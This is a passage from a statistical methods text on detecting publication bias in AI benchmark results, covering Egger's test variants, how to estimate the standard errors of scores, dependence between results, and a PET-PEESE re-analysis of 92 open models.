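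Reviewers have responded to the warning differently. *The Incidence of Contrast-Induced Nephropathy and the Need of Dialysis in Patients Receiving Angiography* acknowledges that the usual funnel plot can mislead for extreme proportions and uses another kind of plot, but still reports Egger's test. *Yellow fever virus infection in non-human primates*, a review of how common the infection is in monkeys, omits the test, partly because a prevalence has no clear "positive" result that researchers would prefer to publish. This objection is weaker for benchmarks, since developers want high scores for their own models, but it applies to the scores of other developers' models that a paper includes for comparison.

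The artefact also affects measurements that aren't proportions. To combine studies with different units, analysts often divide the difference between two group averages by the standard deviation within the groups. The result is a standardised mean difference, *d*, and its usual standard error contains *d* itself:

SE = √((*n*₁ + *n*₂)/(*n*₁*n*₂) + *d*²/(2(*n*₁ + *n*₂)))

A study that overestimates the effect by chance therefore also gets a larger standard error. Zwetsloot, Van Der Naald and colleagues (2017), in *Standardized mean differences cause funnel plot distortion in publication bias assessments*, measured how often this misleads Egger's test. They simulated collections of experiments with no results withheld, 1,000 times for each condition, and counted how often the test gave *p* below 0.05, which a sound test would do about 5% of the time.

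| Experiments in the collection | Subjects in each | True effect (standard deviations) | False alarms, plain difference | False alarms, standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12–30 | 0 | 6.2% | 9.3% |
| 30 | 12–30 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 19.5% |
| 30 | 12–30 | 1 | 4.6% | 67.2% |
| 300 | 12–30 | 1 | 5.9% | 100% |
| 30 | 60–320 | 1 | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| 300 | 60–320 | 1 | 6.2% | 33.9% |

Adding more studies makes the problem worse, because the test gets better at detecting a relation that the formula created.

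Zwetsloot and colleagues then replaced the standard error with 1/√*n*, where *n* is the total number of subjects. With 300 small experiments and a true effect of one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate fell from 100% to 4.3%. When they removed most of the non-significant experiments to imitate publication bias, the revised test detected the asymmetry 72% of the time, about as often as the test on plain differences (69%).

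They also re-analysed five published meta-analyses from their own groups and recent collaborations, all of which had reported asymmetry and attributed it to publication bias. With 1/√*n*, the asymmetry disappeared in three of the five. It remained in the largest, which had 1,392 results, but trim and fill, a method that estimates how many results are missing and adds them to the plot, no longer added any. In the original analysis, it had added 252 results and cut the estimated effect from 0.75 to 0.42.

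This artefact is especially likely when AI researchers train each method only a handful of times and divide the difference in score by the standard deviation between runs. With five runs of each method, the standard error is 0.67 for an observed *d* of 1 and 0.92 for an observed *d* of 3. Both estimates use the same number of runs, so the larger effect looks less precise only because it is larger.

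### Tests that remove the link

Harbord, Egger and Sterne, in *A modified test for small-study effects in meta-analyses of controlled trials*, report that the original test gives too many false alarms on yes-or-no outcomes when effects are large, when there are few events per trial, or when trials are of similar size. Benchmark comparisons can easily meet all three conditions, for example when one model is much better than the other, it gets only a few answers wrong, and everybody uses the same test. The best-known alternatives were designed for medical trials that compare two groups. For benchmarks, the two groups are the answers of two models, and the effect size is usually the log odds ratio, which is the difference between the models' log odds.

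The simplest alternative is the Peters test. It regresses the log odds ratio on one divided by the total sample size, so the predictor contains no information about the result. *Assessment of regression-based methods to adjust for publication bias* (Moreno, Sutton and colleagues, 2009) gives the weights, which depend only on the combined numbers of events and non-events (here, right and wrong answers), regardless of which model gave them.

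The Harbord test keeps a measure of precision but calculates it as if the two models were equally good. Let *R* be the total number of right answers from both models, *W* the total number of wrong ones, and *N* the sum of the two. *Z* is the number of right answers model A gave, minus the number it would have given if both models had the same accuracy. *V* is the variance of *Z* in that case:

*Z* = (A's right answers) − *R* *n*_A / *N*

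*V* = *n*_A *n*_B *R* *W* / (*N*²(*N* − 1))

The test regresses *Z*/√*V* on √*V*, as Harbord, Harris and Sterne describe in *Updated tests for small-study effects in meta-analyses*, and its intercept plays the same role as Egger's. In the first example, model A got 300 of 400 questions right and model B got 280. If the two sets of answers were independent, *Z* would be 10 and *V* about 39.9, so *Z*/*V* would be 0.25, almost exactly the log odds ratio. If 20 right answers moved from B to A, making the scores 320 and 260, the ordinary standard error of the log odds ratio would rise from 0.159 to 0.163, but *V* would stay the same because the totals wouldn't change. The difference is small here, but it grows with the gap between the models.

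The Rücker test runs an ordinary Egger regression on the arcsine scale. Its effect size is arcsin(√*p*_A) − arcsin(√*p*_B), with a standard error of √(1/(4*n*_A) + 1/(4*n*_B)). The test can handle comparisons with no failures on either side, which matters for safety evaluations.

No test is clearly best in simulations. Sterne and colleagues recommend any of the three if the true log odds ratios vary little between studies, with a variance below 0.1. Above that, they found that only the Rücker test with random effects worked reasonably well. That limit is strict for AI, because a variance of 0.1 is a standard deviation of 0.32, which for a baseline model scoring 90% is the difference between no gain and a gain of about 2.5 points. *A modified regression method to test publication bias in meta-analyses with binary outcomes* is more favourable to the Peters test. In its simulations, only three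 regression tests kept an appropriate false-alarm rate regardless of heterogeneity: Peters, a random-effects arcsine test, and a new test that the paper proposes and ranks first for power. That ranking needs confirmation from others, because the new test's inventors chose the conditions in which they tried it.

The Harbord, Peters and Rücker tests all require the number of right and wrong answers for both models, but many papers report only a percentage. A reader can recover the counts if the number of questions is known and the score is the share of right answers, but not if the score is an average of several measures. The Peters and Rücker tests also require question sets of different sizes. If every comparison uses the same 164 questions, the Peters predictor is always 1/328 and the Rücker standard error is always 0.055. The Harbord test still produces a result, because *V* varies with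 the total number of right answers, but it then measures whether the gap between models changes with how many questions they answered correctly, which is a poor guide to missing results.

The tests also assume that the two groups are separate, as patients in a trial are, but two models on a benchmark usually answer the same questions. Treating A's and B's answers as independent puts their difference 1.6 standard errors from zero, while the paired formula used earlier puts it at 2.0. An analyst with paired data can keep the difference in score as the effect size and regress it on 1/√*n* instead of the standard error. The metafor package offers this predictor, along with the sample size and its inverse. Economists have a related method called MAIVE, which predicts each study's variance from its sample size and then runs the regression on the predictions. *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?*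 uses it as a check.

### Which effect size to use

Subtracting the same number from every score does not change the Egger intercept, so reporting scores as gains over one published baseline does not fix the test if the analyst treats that baseline as exact. In the ten-model example, the intercept stays at −16.5 after the subtraction.

Raw scores are defensible in a narrow case, when several groups estimate the same model's accuracy on question sets of very different sizes and the scores lie in the middle of the range. Between 30% and 70%, the standard error for a given *n* varies by only about 8%, so differences in *n* can account for most of the variation in standard error. Scores of different models on one benchmark never meet these conditions.

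The difference between two models' scores on the same questions is usually a better choice, but it is also somewhat related to its standard error. The paired formula depends on *q*, the share of questions that exactly one model gets right, and *q* equals the difference in score plus twice the share that only the weaker model gets right. Suppose the stronger model leads by 20 points on 400 questions. The standard error is 3.0 points if only the weaker model is right on 10% of the questions, and 2.1 points if only the weaker model is right on 1%. It was 2.5 points for models A and B, which were 5 points apart. A larger gap can therefore have a larger or a smaller standard error, and the analyst can't know which without the answers to individual questions. Differences work best when groups repeat the same comparison on fresh questions, neither model is close to 0% or 100%, and the numbers of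 questions vary widely, as in the worked example of Egger's test.

Differences in percentage points become hard to compare near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the errors, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. The log odds ratio reflects this, at 0.20 for the first gain and 0.75 for the second. StatsDirect's *Bias Detection in Meta-analysis*, a guide to the company's statistics software, recommends the log odds ratio for funnel plots because it has no upper or lower limit and the plot has the same shape whether one counts successes or failures. A simple ratio lacks the second property because 95% is only 1.06 times 90%, while the corresponding error rates differ by a factor of two. The log odds ratio is a sensible effect size for nearly saturated benchmarks if the counts are available and the analyst uses one of the modified tests, since using it with the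 original Egger test brings back the artefact.

Elo-type ratings, which come from head-to-head votes between models, are log odds in other units. A lead of *D* points gives odds of winning of 10^(*D*/400), so one unit of log odds is about 174 points and a 100-point lead is a win rate of 64%. With 1,000 votes against one opponent and no draws, the standard error is 11 points at a win rate of 50% and 18 points at 90%. Ratings will therefore be less precise for models far above or below their opponents, even if every result is public. A leaderboard also calculates all its ratings from the same pool of votes, so they aren't independent. Egger's test makes sense for ratings only if separate panels of very different sizes have compared the same two models, and even then the number of votes is a safer predictor than the standard error.

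## Estimating the standard error of a score

Replacing the standard error with 1/√*n* stops a score from affecting its own apparent precision, but it assumes that precision depends mainly on the number of questions. The choice of grading model or evaluation software can matter more, and adding questions doesn't reduce the errors that choice causes. Before running Egger's test, an analyst needs to know which sources of random variation the published standard errors include.

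### Are the questions a sample?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that a benchmark's questions are drawn at random from a much larger population of possible questions, so that the score estimates an underlying skill. The formulas in the earlier sections rest on this assumption.

The alternative is to treat the benchmark as the whole population. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) does this when it estimates a model's accuracy on a full set of questions from its answers to some of them. Under this approach, a group that asks every question has no error from the choice of questions, only from the randomness in the model's answers. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which a model always solves half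 the problems and never solves the rest. The model scores 50% in every run, so its standard error on the fixed benchmark is zero. Miller's assumption would give it a standard error of 5 percentage points on 100 questions.

NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of the agency's guidance on evaluation statistics, accepts both targets. It calls accuracy on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and accuracy on the wider set of similar questions "generalized accuracy". The usual standard error is too large for benchmark accuracy but valid for generalized accuracy.

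*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) argues that treating the questions as fixed suits only special cases, such as a driving-theory test with published questions or a list of important unsolved problems. Most claims about benchmark results are broader ("better at mathematics"), which favours Miller's assumption. The weak point of that assumption is that it treats the questions as a random sample. Benchmark builders write or select questions, often for difficulty, so it is hard to say what population the questions represent.

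Egger's test needs a standard error that reflects why the results in the collection differ from one another. Miller's standard error does this if each group uses fresh questions. If all groups test one model on the same questions, an unusually easy set raises every score together, so Miller's standard error overstates the scatter between scores. The fixed-benchmark standard error fits that scatter better, but it is nearly the same for every group that asks the questions equally often, which leaves too little variation in precision for the test to use. If the model's answers never vary, the fixed-benchmark standard error is zero and precision is infinite.

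### Repeated answers and paired comparisons

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. Wang therefore splits the variance of a score into "data noise", from the choice of questions, and "prediction noise", from random variation in the answers to a given question. If a model answers each of *n* questions *K* times, then:

SE² = (*V*_question + *V*_answer / *K*) / *n*

*V*_question is the variance, across questions, of the model's chance of success. *V*_answer is the variance of its answers to the same question, averaged over all questions. With one answer per question, the two add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the usual standard error formula includes both.

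In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so *V*_question is 1/12 and *V*_answer is 1/6. On 100 questions, this gives the following standard errors in percentage points.

| Answers per question | For new questions | For the same questions | Treating every answer as a separate question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

An analyst who treats ten answers to each of 100 questions as answers to 1,000 different questions wrongly halves the standard error for new questions. Ye cites a study of repeated coding tests in which intervals calculated this way were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

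To separate the two kinds of noise, Wang collects several answers to each question. The prediction noise is the variance among answers to the same question, averaged over questions. The data noise is the variance of the question averages, minus the prediction noise that remains in those averages. In a check on 500 mathematics problems with five answers to each, omitting this subtraction produced errors of about 70% in the estimated variance.

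Most benchmark claims compare two models, and Miller recommends working with the difference in score on each question:

SE(A − B) = √(Var(*s*_A − *s*_B) / *n*) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* SE_A SE_B)

Here *s* is a model's score on one question and *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. For models A and B from the first example, the separate standard errors are 2.2 and 2.3 points and *r* is 0.38, which gives the same 2.5 points as the earlier formula.

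Wang applied the paired calculation to more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise, because models tend to do badly on the same questions and differences in question difficulty cancel. On HumanEval, the standard error for a typical pair was about 6 points without pairing, 4 with pairing, and 1 to 2 with pairing and averaging over many answers. Two groups can therefore use the same questions and differ in precision by a factor of two or more, but a test that uses 1/√*n* as its predictor treats their results as equally precise.

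### Related questions

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so each extra question adds less information than an unrelated one would. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

SE²_clustered = SE²_naive + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group, and *s̄* is the average score. If scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If they always agree, each group counts as one question. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision.

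| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Naive SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

The DROP result looks the most precise of the three with naive standard errors, but RACE-H is 2.6 times as precise as DROP when the standard errors are clustered. A funnel plot that mixed results like these would put some of them at the wrong height and in the wrong order.

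The clustered formula needs a reasonable number of groups. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of having few, using GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each mathematics problem from a template. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The naive 95% intervals were equally wide in both cases, but they contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with ten.

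Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation ρ between questions from the same source using earlier results, then multiplying the naive standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ), where *m* is the number of questions per source. With ρ = 0.74 and ten variants per template, the multiplier is 2.77, which raises the naive standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, ρ was only about 0.04, but with 20 tasks from each of two projects the multiplier was still 1.3.

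The correction restored coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) to 93–98%. Resampling whole projects from the evaluated tasks instead gave coverage of 53% with two projects and 0% with one, because differences between projects can't be estimated from a single project. Qiu's method did less well on scores that count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds, with coverage of 85% and 76% in the two most concentrated designs.

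### Prompts, judges, software and training runs

Changing the wording of the prompt can move a score. So can changing the judge, which is often another language model that grades the answers. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures these errors with a pilot study that runs the same items through different combinations of prompts, judges and settings. A mixed model, a regression that divides variance among several sources, then estimates how much each one contributes. The main terms in the resulting standard error are:

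SE² = σ²_item / *n* + σ²_prompt / *V* + σ²_judge / *M* + σ²_item×judge / (*nM*) + …

*V* is the number of prompts and *M* is the number of judges. The item×judge term covers disagreement between judges about particular answers. Adding questions reduces only the terms with *n* in the denominator, so a score from one prompt and one judge keeps the full prompt and judge errors however long the test is.

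On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, overall differences between three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the prompt terms for 2.7%. These shares depend on which prompts the analyst includes. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt because it left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so software cut off many responses. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%.

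In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the coverage of naive 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt fell from a reasonable level with 100 matches to 78% with 2,000. Coverage fell because more matches narrow the interval around the average for that judge and prompt, while the target is the average over all three judges and five prompts.

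The size of the correction depends on that choice of target. If every result in a meta-analysis comes from the same judge, the judge's strictness shifts them all and adds nothing to the scatter between them, so an analyst should include the judge term only if the judges differ between results. When the same judge scores two models, its general strictness cancels out of the difference between their scores, but any preference for one model's style remains.

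Test software can cause larger errors than prompts. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, the research group Epoch AI found that one model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. Changing the scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and controls its steps) moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* identifies faults at API providers, the companies that host models for others to use, as the biggest source of evaluation errors. Faults like cut-off responses mostly push scores down, so they create a bias that no standard error covers.

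Messing also reanalysed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its published intervals include only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. After Messing added the variation between harnesses (scaffolds), which had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

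Training also depends on a random seed, which sets details such as the order of the training data. The error this adds matters for a claim that one training method beats another, but not for a claim about one finished model. Wang points out that question-level data can't reveal this error, because one seed affects the answers to many questions. To estimate it, researchers have to train the model several times with different seeds and divide the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of runs. When Wang compared models that differed only in their seed, statistically significant differences were more common than expected by chance on the Natural Questions benchmark and less common on HellaSwag.

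### What a 3-point error does to Egger's test

Suppose several groups test the same model, whose true accuracy is 80%, on fresh questions. The naive standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4.0 points, with 100 questions and 0.4 points with 10,000. Suppose also that each group's choice of prompt, judge and software adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points, slightly less than the variation Messing found between harnesses. The variances of independent errors add, so the full standard error is √(4.0² + 3²) = 5.0 points with 100 questions and √(0.4² + 3²) = 3.0 points with 10,000.

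The variance of the small test was 100 times that of the large one. With the 3-point error added, it is 2.7 times, below the usual minimum of 4 for running Egger's test. Any added error above about 2.3 points would put the ratio below 4. With a 3-point error, the ratio would be above 4 only if the small test had fewer than 58 questions.

Naive standard errors also distort the correction for missing results. Suppose the groups publish only scores above 80%. If the errors are normally distributed, the average published score is too high by 0.80 times the full standard error.

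| Questions | Naive SE (points) | Full SE (points) | Average published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 84.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 82.4% |

A PET regression on the full standard errors gives 80.0% at a standard error of zero, which is correct. On the naive ones it gives 82.2%, and the Egger intercept falls from 0.80 to 0.44. The analyst would believe that the large tests were almost free of bias, when in fact they were inflated by 2.4 points. Adding a heterogeneity term changes the weights but not this result, because the naive standard error is still the predictor. (The calculation holds each standard error fixed, although in practice it would change slightly with the score.)

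### Very small tests

The formulas also assume that the average of many answers is close to normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that this assumption is poor for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. Such tests are increasingly common because expert questions cost so much to write. In their simulations, nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Clustered standard errors were also too small when there was little data.

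That shortfall is modest compared with the 51% and 78% that Qiu and Messing found. Egger's test has a bigger problem with scores at the ends of the scale. A model that gets all 20 questions right has a naive standard error of zero, so its precision is infinite and the regression can't include it. An analyst who drops such results removes the best and worst scores from the collection, which is also a form of selection.

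Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals, an older method designed for proportions, or Bayesian intervals. With the uniform prior they use, the Bayesian counterpart of the standard error is 4.3 points for 20 right answers out of 20 and 10.4 points for 10 out of 20. For the perfect score, 4.3 points describes the uncertainty much better than zero does. But that score still looks more than twice as precise as the score of 10 on the same number of questions, so the artefact from the previous section remains.

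### When researchers choose the standard error

The mistakes in the standard error described so far are unrelated to the result, but researchers may also choose a method of calculation because it makes their result significant. Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025) examine this problem in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*. AI researchers have a lot of freedom to choose the method, and the choice can matter. If the standard errors for Miller's MGSM scores applied to a 2-point gain, the gain would be 2.3 standard errors from zero using the naive standard error and 1.2 using the clustered one.

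Suppose some researchers don't change their estimates but shrink the standard errors until the results are significant. The smallest estimates need the largest reductions in standard error, so small effects end up looking precise and the funnel becomes asymmetrical. Egger's test would detect the asymmetry, but the usual interpretation would be wrong, because the plain average of the estimates is unbiased. Weighting by precision introduces a bias, and extrapolating to a standard error of zero makes it larger. When researchers change their models in ways that affect both the estimate and the standard error, inflated results can also look precise, and the usual corrections can do worse than the plain average.

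The remedy that Irsova and colleagues propose is MAIVE, the economists' method mentioned earlier, which predicts variances from sample sizes:

SE² = ψ₀ + ψ₁ / *N*

The method relies on the idea that researchers can adjust a standard error more easily than they can collect more data. Irsova and colleagues compared it with PET-PEESE on psychology findings that several laboratories had later tried to replicate. Where the method's conditions held, it reduced bias more than PET-PEESE did in 75% of cases. In 239 other meta-analyses, mostly from economics, it gave an estimate closer to zero in 71%, but nobody knows the true effects there.

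The method needs a strong relation between variance and 1/*N*. The *F*-statistic measures the strength of that relation, and the method's inventors advise caution if it is below 10. The method also needs at least about ten estimates, and sample sizes that researchers did not choose based on the result they expected.

AI results can violate these conditions in several ways. If everybody uses the same benchmark, *N* is constant and the first regression can't estimate a slope. If questions come in groups, *N* overstates the information, as it does for DROP. Sample size is also easier to change than in most observational research, since a developer can run part of a benchmark. The Decoder reports that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench problems for two of its models, citing infrastructure issues. That need not have been selective, but it shows that *N* is partly the developer's choice.

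MAIVE can also fail when it fits the reported variances perfectly. In the 80% example, the naive variances are 16 and 0.16, which MAIVE fits exactly with ψ₀ = 0 and ψ₁ = 1,600, so it returns the same standard errors of 4.0 and 0.4 points. The full variances would give ψ₀ = 9, the square of the missing 3-point error. MAIVE can smooth out one group's suspiciously small standard error, but it can't restore an error that every group left out. A fitted ψ₀ close to zero is a warning that the reported standard errors may include only the variation from questions and answers.

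### Rebuilding a missing standard error

Reports often give no standard error to correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. An analyst's options depend on what the report contains.

| Available information | Starting estimate | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Result for each question | Paired or clustered formula | Omits prompt, judge, software and training errors |
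| Score and number of questions | √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) | Also omits clustering |
| Average of several answers per question | The same formula, with *n* as the number of questions | Usually too large |
| Two models' scores on the same questions | Wang's rule: √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for one of them | Rough, and untested outside right-or-wrong tasks |
| Two models' scores on separate questions | √(SE_A² + SE_B²) | Omits any difference in set-up |
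| 95% interval | Width divided by 3.92 | May count only repeated runs |

Wang's rule works because the correlation between two models usually cancels about half of the combined variance. For models A and B, it gives 2.2 points, close to the 2.5 from the paired formula. The rule is less reliable when models score near chance.

The analyst can then multiply this estimate by a factor for related questions, such as Miller's ratio for that benchmark, and add the variance from prompts, judges and software. A pilot study is the best source for that variance. Without one, the analyst can repeat Egger's test with several plausible values, say 0, 2 and 4 points, and check whether the conclusion changes. The analyst should choose the rule before looking at the funnel plot and apply it to every result in the collection. Otherwise the reconstruction can create the spurious precision that Irsova and colleagues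 warn about.

In some cases it is better to stop the analysis. If a report doesn't give the number of questions, any standard error is a guess. The same is true of a composite score with no information about its spread, or a test whose questions all come from one or two sources, unless earlier results supply the missing correlation. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, which is a sensible minimum here too. Arawjo also found that significance tests on raw scores from a judge model give too many false positives, even when the judge agrees closely with human graders, so the standard errors of those scores mean little without a set of human grades. If the variance ratio falls below 4 once the analyst has added plausible errors, the results differ too little in precision for Egger's test.

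## Selecting comparable and independent results

Besides correct standard errors, Egger's test assumes that the results are independent and comparable. AI results are often not independent, because researchers reuse questions and models. They are often not comparable either, because small tests tend to differ from large ones in more than size.

### Four ways results depend on each other

Papers often use the same questions, so their errors tend to be positively correlated. Sharing only some of the questions makes the correlation weaker but doesn't remove it. Suppose one group compares models A and B on 1,600 questions and another compares them on only 100 of those questions. If the models give the same answers both times, the errors in the two results have a correlation of √(100/1,600), or 0.25.

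The same models also appear on many benchmarks. A model with unusually good training data will probably do well on most of them, so its scores are not independent tests of its design.

Many models are variants of one base model, which a developer trained from scratch. Other groups fine-tune the base model (train it further on a narrower task), merge it with related models or compress it, and the variants inherit its strengths. Thirty papers on thirty variants may therefore contain only one independent test of the base model's architecture.

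Researchers also often compare a new method with scores copied from earlier papers or a leaderboard instead of rerunning the older methods, so one measurement can enter a collection many times. In the worked example of ten gains, entering every result twice would leave the Egger intercept at 1.5 but reduce its standard error from 0.61 to 0.43. The *p*-value would fall from 0.014 to 0.0005 without any new data.

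For an average, a simple formula gives the cost of dependence. If *k* results have the same standard error and every pair of errors has correlation *r*, the variance of their average is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* times the variance of one result. The average is then as precise as one based on this many independent results:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Suppose 12 papers each test a new method on fresh questions and subtract the same published baseline score. If the baseline's error is as large as the error in each new score, half the error variance of each gain comes from the baseline, so the correlation *r* between any two gains is 0.5. The 12 gains then carry as much information as 12/6.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding papers hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which is 2 here.

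How much a shared error harms Egger's test depends on which results share it. A mistake in a baseline used for every result shifts the average but doesn't tilt the funnel plot, while an error shared only by the small evaluations does tilt it. Suppose a collection has five large evaluations with a standard error of 1 point, five small ones with a standard error of 5 points, and no real small-study effect. The small evaluations all use variants of one base model, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If an analyst treats all ten results as independent, the calculated standard error of the Egger intercept will be 0.57 instead of the correct 0.97. At the 5% threshold, the test will then give a false positive about 25% of the time.

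### Difficulty, date and effort

True effects can also vary with benchmark size. Newer, harder benchmarks are often small, while many older, easier ones have thousands of questions. In an invented example, model A beats model B on both an easy benchmark and a hard one.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 100 |
| Model A's true score | 97% | 40% |
| Model B's true score | 95% | 30% |
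| True gain (points) | 2 | 10 |
| Questions that only one model gets right | 6% | 26% |
| Standard error of the gain (points) | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Suppose five groups run each of the two tests on fresh questions, and all ten groups publish. From one test to the other, the expected gain rises by 8 points and the standard error by 4, so the expected Egger intercept is 2.0, with a standard error of 0.57. Egger's test would be significant at the 5% level in roughly nine out of ten such collections, although no group withheld results. The PET regression would give a "corrected" gain of zero, even though A is better on both tests.

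Part of this slope comes from the percentage scale. In log odds the two gains are 0.53 and 0.44, which are close enough to produce little slope. But changing the scale can't remove the slope when one model has a special advantage on hard questions. If A scored 50% on the hard test, its gain there would be 0.85 in log odds, well above the 0.53 on the easy test.

Models also improve between publications. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, compared the models in 12,668 papers with the best model publicly available at the time of testing, using Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. The median gap was smaller, 3.52 points, in the 746 papers that stated a test date and used a rated model, so the size of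 the lag is uncertain. Still, two papers from the same month can easily cover models of very different capability.

A technique, such as a way of writing prompts, may help weak models a lot and strong ones hardly at all. If the early tests were small pilots on weak models and the later ones were large tests on strong models, the small tests would show bigger gains even if every result were published. An analyst could check for this by sorting the results by test date, but Gringras and Salahshoor found that only 18.4% of full-text papers give that date.

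Testers also put in different amounts of effort. They may turn a model's reasoning mode on or off, give it tools or not, and spend a day or a month on the prompts. Among full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% state whether reasoning was on. A small test by specialists who tune every prompt may give higher scores than a large automated run, while a small test of a free chatbot may give lower ones. Differences in effort can therefore make the funnel plot asymmetric in either direction. Sterne and colleagues describe a similar problem in observational medical research, where large studies based on routine records may control for confounding less well than small studies designed for the purpose.

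The usual remedy is to add the suspected cause to the regression, as in the example of teachers' expectations. Chen (2026), in *Evaluating methods for testing publication bias in meta-analyses with confounding covariates*, writes the extended test in this form, here with difficulty and date as the two extra variables:

*y* = *b* + *a* × SE + *c*₁ × difficulty + *c*₂ × date + *u* + *e*

The term *u* represents unexplained differences in true effects, and *e* is sampling error. If the analyst includes every variable related to both the effect and the standard error, the false-alarm rate should be close to the intended rate. Some analysts first remove the influence of difficulty from the effects and then test what remains against the standard error. Chen warns that this two-step method understates the slope when difficulty and standard error are correlated. Removing the influence of difficulty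 from the standard errors as well fixes the problem, but it gives the same coefficient as the single regression, so the two-step method has no advantage.

The extended test doesn't solve the problem in the two-test example. Every hard test there has a standard error of 5 points and every easy one has a standard error of 1, so no regression can separate the effects of difficulty and precision. The analyst would need some large hard tests or small easy ones.

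### PET-PEESE on 92 open models

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) applied PET-PEESE to benchmark results in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, so their study is a useful check on these assumptions. They collected 92 open models from 2019 to 2024 to find out which design decisions predict benchmark scores once size and the amount of training text are known. The models had between 11 million and 110 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

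The study excluded fine-tuned and merged variants, and counted two base models as distinct only if they differed in architecture or training data. It took some scores from the public Open LLM Leaderboard and tested the remaining models with the same settings. Information about architecture and training data reduced the error in predicting scores by about 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. The mix of training data, especially the share of computer code, mattered more than architectural choices unrelated to size.

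Developers are more likely to release a model that does well, so Liu and colleagues added a check for publication bias. They call models that nobody trained or reported "inherently unobservable" and say they can't comment on them. Their check covers only the results they could see, where noisy estimates might look large and attract attention.

For each architectural option, they compared the models that used it with the other models, adjusting for parameters and training text. This gave a difference in accuracy on each of six benchmarks, and they regressed the six differences on their standard errors. The options belong to three features: positional embeddings, which represent word order; layer normalisation, which keeps values inside the model in a stable range; and attention, which determines how the model draws on earlier text.

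| Feature | Option | Regression reported | Corrected effect in points (95% interval) | Egger *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positional embeddings | ALiBi | PEESE | −2.0 (−7.8 to 3.9) | 0.013 |
| Positional embeddings | Learned | PET | 5.4 (−7.2 to 17.9) | 0.240 |
| Positional embeddings | RoPE | PEESE | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.2) | 0.076 |
| Layer normalisation | Non-parametric | PEESE | −3.4 (−8.6 to 1.8) | 0.031 |
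| Layer normalisation | Parametric | PEESE | −1.3 (−2.7 to 0.0) | 0.021 |
| Layer normalisation | RMSNorm | PET | 2.3 (0.9 to 3.8) | 0.133 |
| Attention | Full | PEESE | 1.1 (0.2 to 2.0) | 0.014 |
| Attention | Grouped-query | PET | 3.4 (0.6 to 6.3) | 0.290 |
| Attention | Local and full | PET | 1.3 (−1.8 to 4.3) | 0.358 |
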